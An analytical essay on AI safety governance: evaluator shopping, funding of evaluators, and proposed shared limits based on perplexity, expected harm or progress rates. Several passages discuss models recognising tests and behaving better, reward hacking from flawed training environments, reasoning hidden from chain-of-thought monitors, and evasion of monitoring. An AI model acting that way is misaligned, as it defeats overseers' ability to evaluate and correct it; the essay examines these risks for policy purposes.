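Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks needed good credit ratings to sell mortgage-backed bonds. A bank chose and paid the agency that rated its bonds, and could switch to a competitor if it expected a better rating there. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

Developers that can choose among evaluators' results are more likely to get an unsafe model passed, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three AI evaluators each pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that consults all three and publishes only the best result would get an unsafe model passed about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9^3), compared with 10% if it hired one at random. A drug sponsor has the same advantage when it chooses which outcome to report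 after seeing the results.

Developers who choose their own evaluators could pick lenient ones, which Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping." It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the top-rated ones to developers at random. In 2010, the US Senate voted to assign credit rating agencies in a similar way, but the final law ordered a study first, and the SEC never adopted the system.

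A single standards body that did its own testing would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, though it could still be lenient with all of them. The planned Standards Authority would make this shopping possible again if it certified several auditors and let each developer choose one.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider credit ratings the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators. They doubt that a public majority on the board is enough protection, because public members can have conflicts of interest too, and these can change over time. They would separate three jobs and their funding:

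- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would pay for this work. In the water example, it would include the limit of 0.1 extra attacks a year.
- **Shared test infrastructure**, such as the simulated utility network, is where industry money would go. Companies could fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. For example, RAND could contribute its experience with classified work and the Center for Democracy and Technology its knowledge of civil rights, and together they could coordinate existing evaluators.

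Companies would also have to sign a single agreement to provide money and access to their models, including internal ones, for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to improve the tests but would not write them.

This is the most careful of the 2026 designs about who pays for what, but the first two jobs are hard to separate. If industry-funded engineers built a more difficult network, a model that used to succeed in 20% of runs might succeed in only 9%, fall below the 10% cut-off and pass, without any change to the specification. The people who write the cut-off would also need to approve changes to the network. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would block a model that failed or who would provide the neutral money. Taxpayers or foundations could provide it, but critics already distrust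 some of the foundations that fund AI safety research.

### Capture, distrust and immature tests

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as "regulatory capture". He and the investor Bill Gurley point out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Warren thinks an industry-funded regulator is too soft on its members, whereas Sacks fears rules strict enough to keep out other companies. Independent board members and neutral funding help with both problems, but smaller competitors also need a regulator with a narrow scope and a right to appeal its decisions.

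Kahn reports that in July Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct federal regulation. A newcomer can ignore a private body more easily than a licensing agency, but only while review remains voluntary. Once review becomes mandatory, established companies could be helping to write the test that a new rival must pass.

The proposals address the concern about small developers by exempting most of them. Anthropic would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hassabis would cover any model that scores high enough. A startup with $50 million in revenue, a $200 million research budget and a model as good as the best in the world would be exempt under Anthropic's proposal but covered under Hassabis's. His approach ties coverage more closely to how dangerous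 a model is, and a common fund could pay for the testing instead of the startup.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to accommodate. Hassabis would test them like any other frontier model. Their developers can't recall them after release, so reviewing them beforehand is more useful than reviewing closed models. But many businesses prefer open models because they are cheap and easy to customize, and a wrongful delay would also hurt everyone who planned to build on them.

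Some critics also distrust evaluators with close ties to the companies, and self-regulation in general. Olson calls Meta's Oversight Board, an earlier attempt at self-regulation, largely toothless. Nguyen and colleagues argue that allied governments won't readily accept standards from an industry-funded American body. They would reserve seats for those governments and for public interest groups, and make evaluation a profession with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, which would take years.

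The tests may also not be good enough to base a decision on. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were AI officials at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Results often come without a margin of error, and models keep changing after they pass. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time, and stating that early findings are provisional.

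That is sensible for the certificate, but it can't replace a limit. Even if the water-utility developer had an excellent process, somebody would still have to decide whether to release a model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 100. A standards body or an agency could set the limit at 0.1 extra attacks a year now, even if the tests keep changing.

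## Proposals for one limit shared by all developers

Even with a published limit of 0.1 extra attacks a year, each developer could estimate its model's risk in its own way. In late 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief scientists debated a simpler proposal to measure every developer's models on one technical scale and agree on a number that nobody may pass until monitoring improves. A paper published in July had tried to convert the companies' existing thresholds into a common unit of harm. Either approach would leave developers less room to interpret their own criteria, but somebody would still have to choose the scale and the number.

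### What perplexity measures

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model estimates how likely each possible next token is, and developers check how much probability it gave to the one that came next.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the model's pretraining loss on this passage, also called its log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

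In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other methods mainly make use of it. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 to encourage a shared standard, although this shows competitors where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76.

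Computing power would be easier to check, but it has become a poor guide to ability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law on frontier models applies only above that level.

### Pachocki's first limit

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that by then today's methods of checking a model's behavior will work less well and models will detect more often that they are being tested.

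He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying within the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could help bring fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves.

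OpenAI could soon reach the 0.68–0.70 range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a log-perplexity of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, it would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

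This projection is rough. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI admits it had little text for the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The best argument for a perplexity limit is that it could work against dangers nobody has thought of. A capability threshold for attacks on water utilities is useful only if somebody has imagined such attacks and built a test for them. But not knowing the dangers also makes it hard to choose the limit. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Pachocki extrapolated his range from recent progress rather than deriving it from a tolerated level of risk, so the right limit could be 0.72 or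 0.65.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles, quoted in a commentary of the same title (Downes, 2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each threshold. The principles do not specify the first limit, who would enforce it, or how anyone would test whether safeguards are sufficient.

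Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI offers the principles as a starting point, but a developer could endorse both today without changing its training plans.

The test of safeguards may be the hardest gap to fill. If the milestone were a monitor that catches 99% of sabotage attempts planted by testers, a developer that wanted to resume training would have a reason to plant obvious ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers would have to stay at the first limit indefinitely or pass it on weak evidence.

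### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. The capability index is Anthropic's version of a index combining many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. On the scale described in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

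| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These figures support Kaplan's objection. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

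These examples come from a period when reinforcement learning was improving quickly and pretraining was not. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In 2026 loss and ability have moved together more closely, at least at Anthropic, but loss still doesn't rank models reliably. Opus 5.5 has a worse loss than the August internal model but scores higher on the index.

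In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open models to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best models normally gained 20 points a year, they would still gain about 10 under a fixed limit, with a range of 7 to 15. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit pushed companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

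Pachocki wants to hold development at a given level until monitoring catches up. A limit on perplexity alone wouldn't do that, though halving the speed of progress would still give safety researchers more time.

### Gaming the measure and changing the training

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Companies normally want good scores, but under this limit a developer that wanted to keep training would benefit from a bad one. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training goal, and letting the format of the test text drift from what the model has seen. None of these has to weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it costs the developer almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, a company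 would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Stein-Perlman made much the same objection in a comment on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Manheim replied that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage it for a particular set of text. Evaluators inside the companies could look for sabotage, but they would find it harder to judge a change with a plausible technical purpose, such as a new learning rate schedule.

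Kaplan's third objection is about safety. If a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of doing what its developers intended.

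As evidence, Kaplan gives the misbehavior scores (lower is better) of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. From the weakest pretrained model to the strongest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main worry, because it varies the strength of pretraining rather than the amount of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would use extra reinforcement learning to bring a small model up to a larger one's ability, then compare how the two behave.

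OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. It has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He argues, however, that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Even if he is right, a stronger monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Both dangers seem real, and neither company has shown which is larger.

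Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could cover all of these, so the two companies disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about what to measure.

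### The same text in different units

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes perplexity hard to compare. As Manheim points out, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and this lowers its models' perplexity per token.

Suppose two companies' models are equally good at predicting a 100-word passage, and each has a total loss of 120 on it. Company A splits the passage into 150 tokens, so its model's loss per token is 0.80. Company B splits it into 200, so its model's loss per token is 0.60. A rule that stops development when loss per token falls below 0.70 would stop B and let A continue. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage, say 600, would give both models the same result, 0.20.

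OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. The arithmetic is easy, but Manheim had objected that a company proposing a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. Without the adjustment, Anthropic's models would have looked much closer to the limit than OpenAI's.

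The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which Anthropic presumably can't use, so Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If developers agreed on a public text, models trained on it could get an unrealistically low loss. If they used a secret one, somebody would have to choose it, keep it from every developer and replace it when it leaked. A text heavy in code might also favor a different company from one heavy in biology.

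### Putting company thresholds in one unit of harm

Anterola and colleagues start from the thresholds companies already have. They propose a common minimum for each type of danger and a shared way to measure it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure different things in their thresholds for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has no such threshold. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model that can automate attacks but is available only to a few trusted defenders could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues still think a common minimum is feasible at the High level because both thresholds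 describe roughly the same kind of attack. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at other developers.

To translate the thresholds, they estimate expected harm for each type of attack:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the results. When an attack has several steps that must all succeed, they multiply the chances of success for each step, as the water-utility developer did. When attackers have two ways to complete a step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances that the first and second ways work.

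The second formula shows what the water developer's test misses. Ten percent of attempts got into the office network. If the model gave attackers another way in that also worked 10% of the time, the chance of getting in would rise to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With 200 attempts a year, successful attacks would rise from 0.2 to 0.38 a year, above the 0.3 the board allowed. The model would still pass, because the developer tests only the crossing from the office network to the pumps.

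A simplified example with one type of attack shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose a model increases the number of attempts by 1% and the chance of success from, say, 10% to 10.1%, while the harm per success stays the same. Total harm then rises by about 2% (1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201). Suppose also that society will tolerate $5 billion a year in added harm.

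| Existing yearly harm | Harm added by the model | Result with a $5 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (losses reported to the FBI in 2024) | $0.3 billion | Pass |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | Pass |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | Fail |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | Fail |

Whether the model passes depends on which estimate of existing harm the assessor uses, even within the confidence interval. The FBI's figure covers only reported losses, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a threshold based on it would substantially understate the harm. The 1% increases are uncertain too. The best public evidence on what models can do comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which doesn't directly measure how often criminals would succeed.

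Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public programming interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for downloadable weights. If the developer claimed a factor of 0.4 because it serves only vetted customers, the middle estimate would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion and the model would pass. Of all the factors, this one has the weakest evidence, so an assessor would need to check it especially carefully.

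Anterola and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations and, like Koessler and colleagues, would not let such a calculation decide whether a model is released. That seems right given the uncertainty. The formula is still useful because a developer who uses it must state each assumption separately. An outsider who doubts the 0.4 can replace it with 0.8 and see that the model fails.

Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers at least have losses to count. Suppose that for biological attacks, each of the three factors in the formula could be 100 times higher at the top of its plausible range than at the bottom. Their product could then vary by a factor of a million, and almost any model could pass or fail. A precise threshold would have hidden this uncertainty, so they instead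 use the formula to identify the evidence that someone would need to collect.

### Measuring a change in the rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the limit on the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, because faster research could make many dangers worse without causing any particular one. Their test has three steps: choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They say this test would cover the thresholds of all three leading developers.

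METR's study of Anthropic showed how much the answer depends on the baseline, but the choice of models and dates matters too. Anthropic's public models gained 4.7 index points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, a rate of about 28 points a year. Its internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, a rate of 42 points a year. These are too few models to establish either trend, but a company allowed to choose between the rates after seeing them could make its progress look 50% faster.

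The choice of measure can matter even more. In April Epoch AI checked four measures for signs that progress had sped up since 2023. Three showed strong evidence of it, and reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of data on that measure from before reasoning models. The first three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A committee that picked the fourth measure might have concluded that progress had not sped up.

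### Choosing the number and lifting the limit

If developers agreed on the text, the unit and the number, a shared limit would settle some of the disputes that arise when each sets its own criteria. Outsiders could compare companies directly. A developer would need the others' agreement to loosen a definition shortly before a release, whereas Anthropic loosened its security standard on its own eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If somebody enforced the limit on everyone, developers would also have less reason to point to a rival's weaker criteria.

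The developers would then argue about the number. OpenAI and Anthropic already know their own scores, so each can work out how soon a proposed limit would stop it. The leading company has a reason to ask for a lower number, and a company slightly behind has a reason to prefer one that stops the leader long enough for others to catch up. At OpenAI's recent pace, 0.70 and 0.68 are only about seven weeks apart. The milestone for lifting the limit could therefore matter much more than the limit, and it is the part of Pachocki's proposal that relies most on judgement.

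Using several measures, as Kaplan suggests, would catch more of what perplexity misses but would also bring back some discretion. Suppose a model stays within the limit on loss, exceeds the limit on the capability index and gives unclear results when tested for evading monitors. Anyone can apply the rule if one breach is enough to stop training, but if the results have to be weighed together, the decision again depends on who weighs them, much as it does with Anthropic's risk reports.

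Expected harm is harder to measure than perplexity, but more people can take part in choosing a limit on it. Members of a parliament can debate whether $5 billion a year in added cybercrime is too much. They would have to rely heavily on experts to decide whether a log-perplexity of 0.70 is too low, and many of those experts work for the companies that the limit would restrict.
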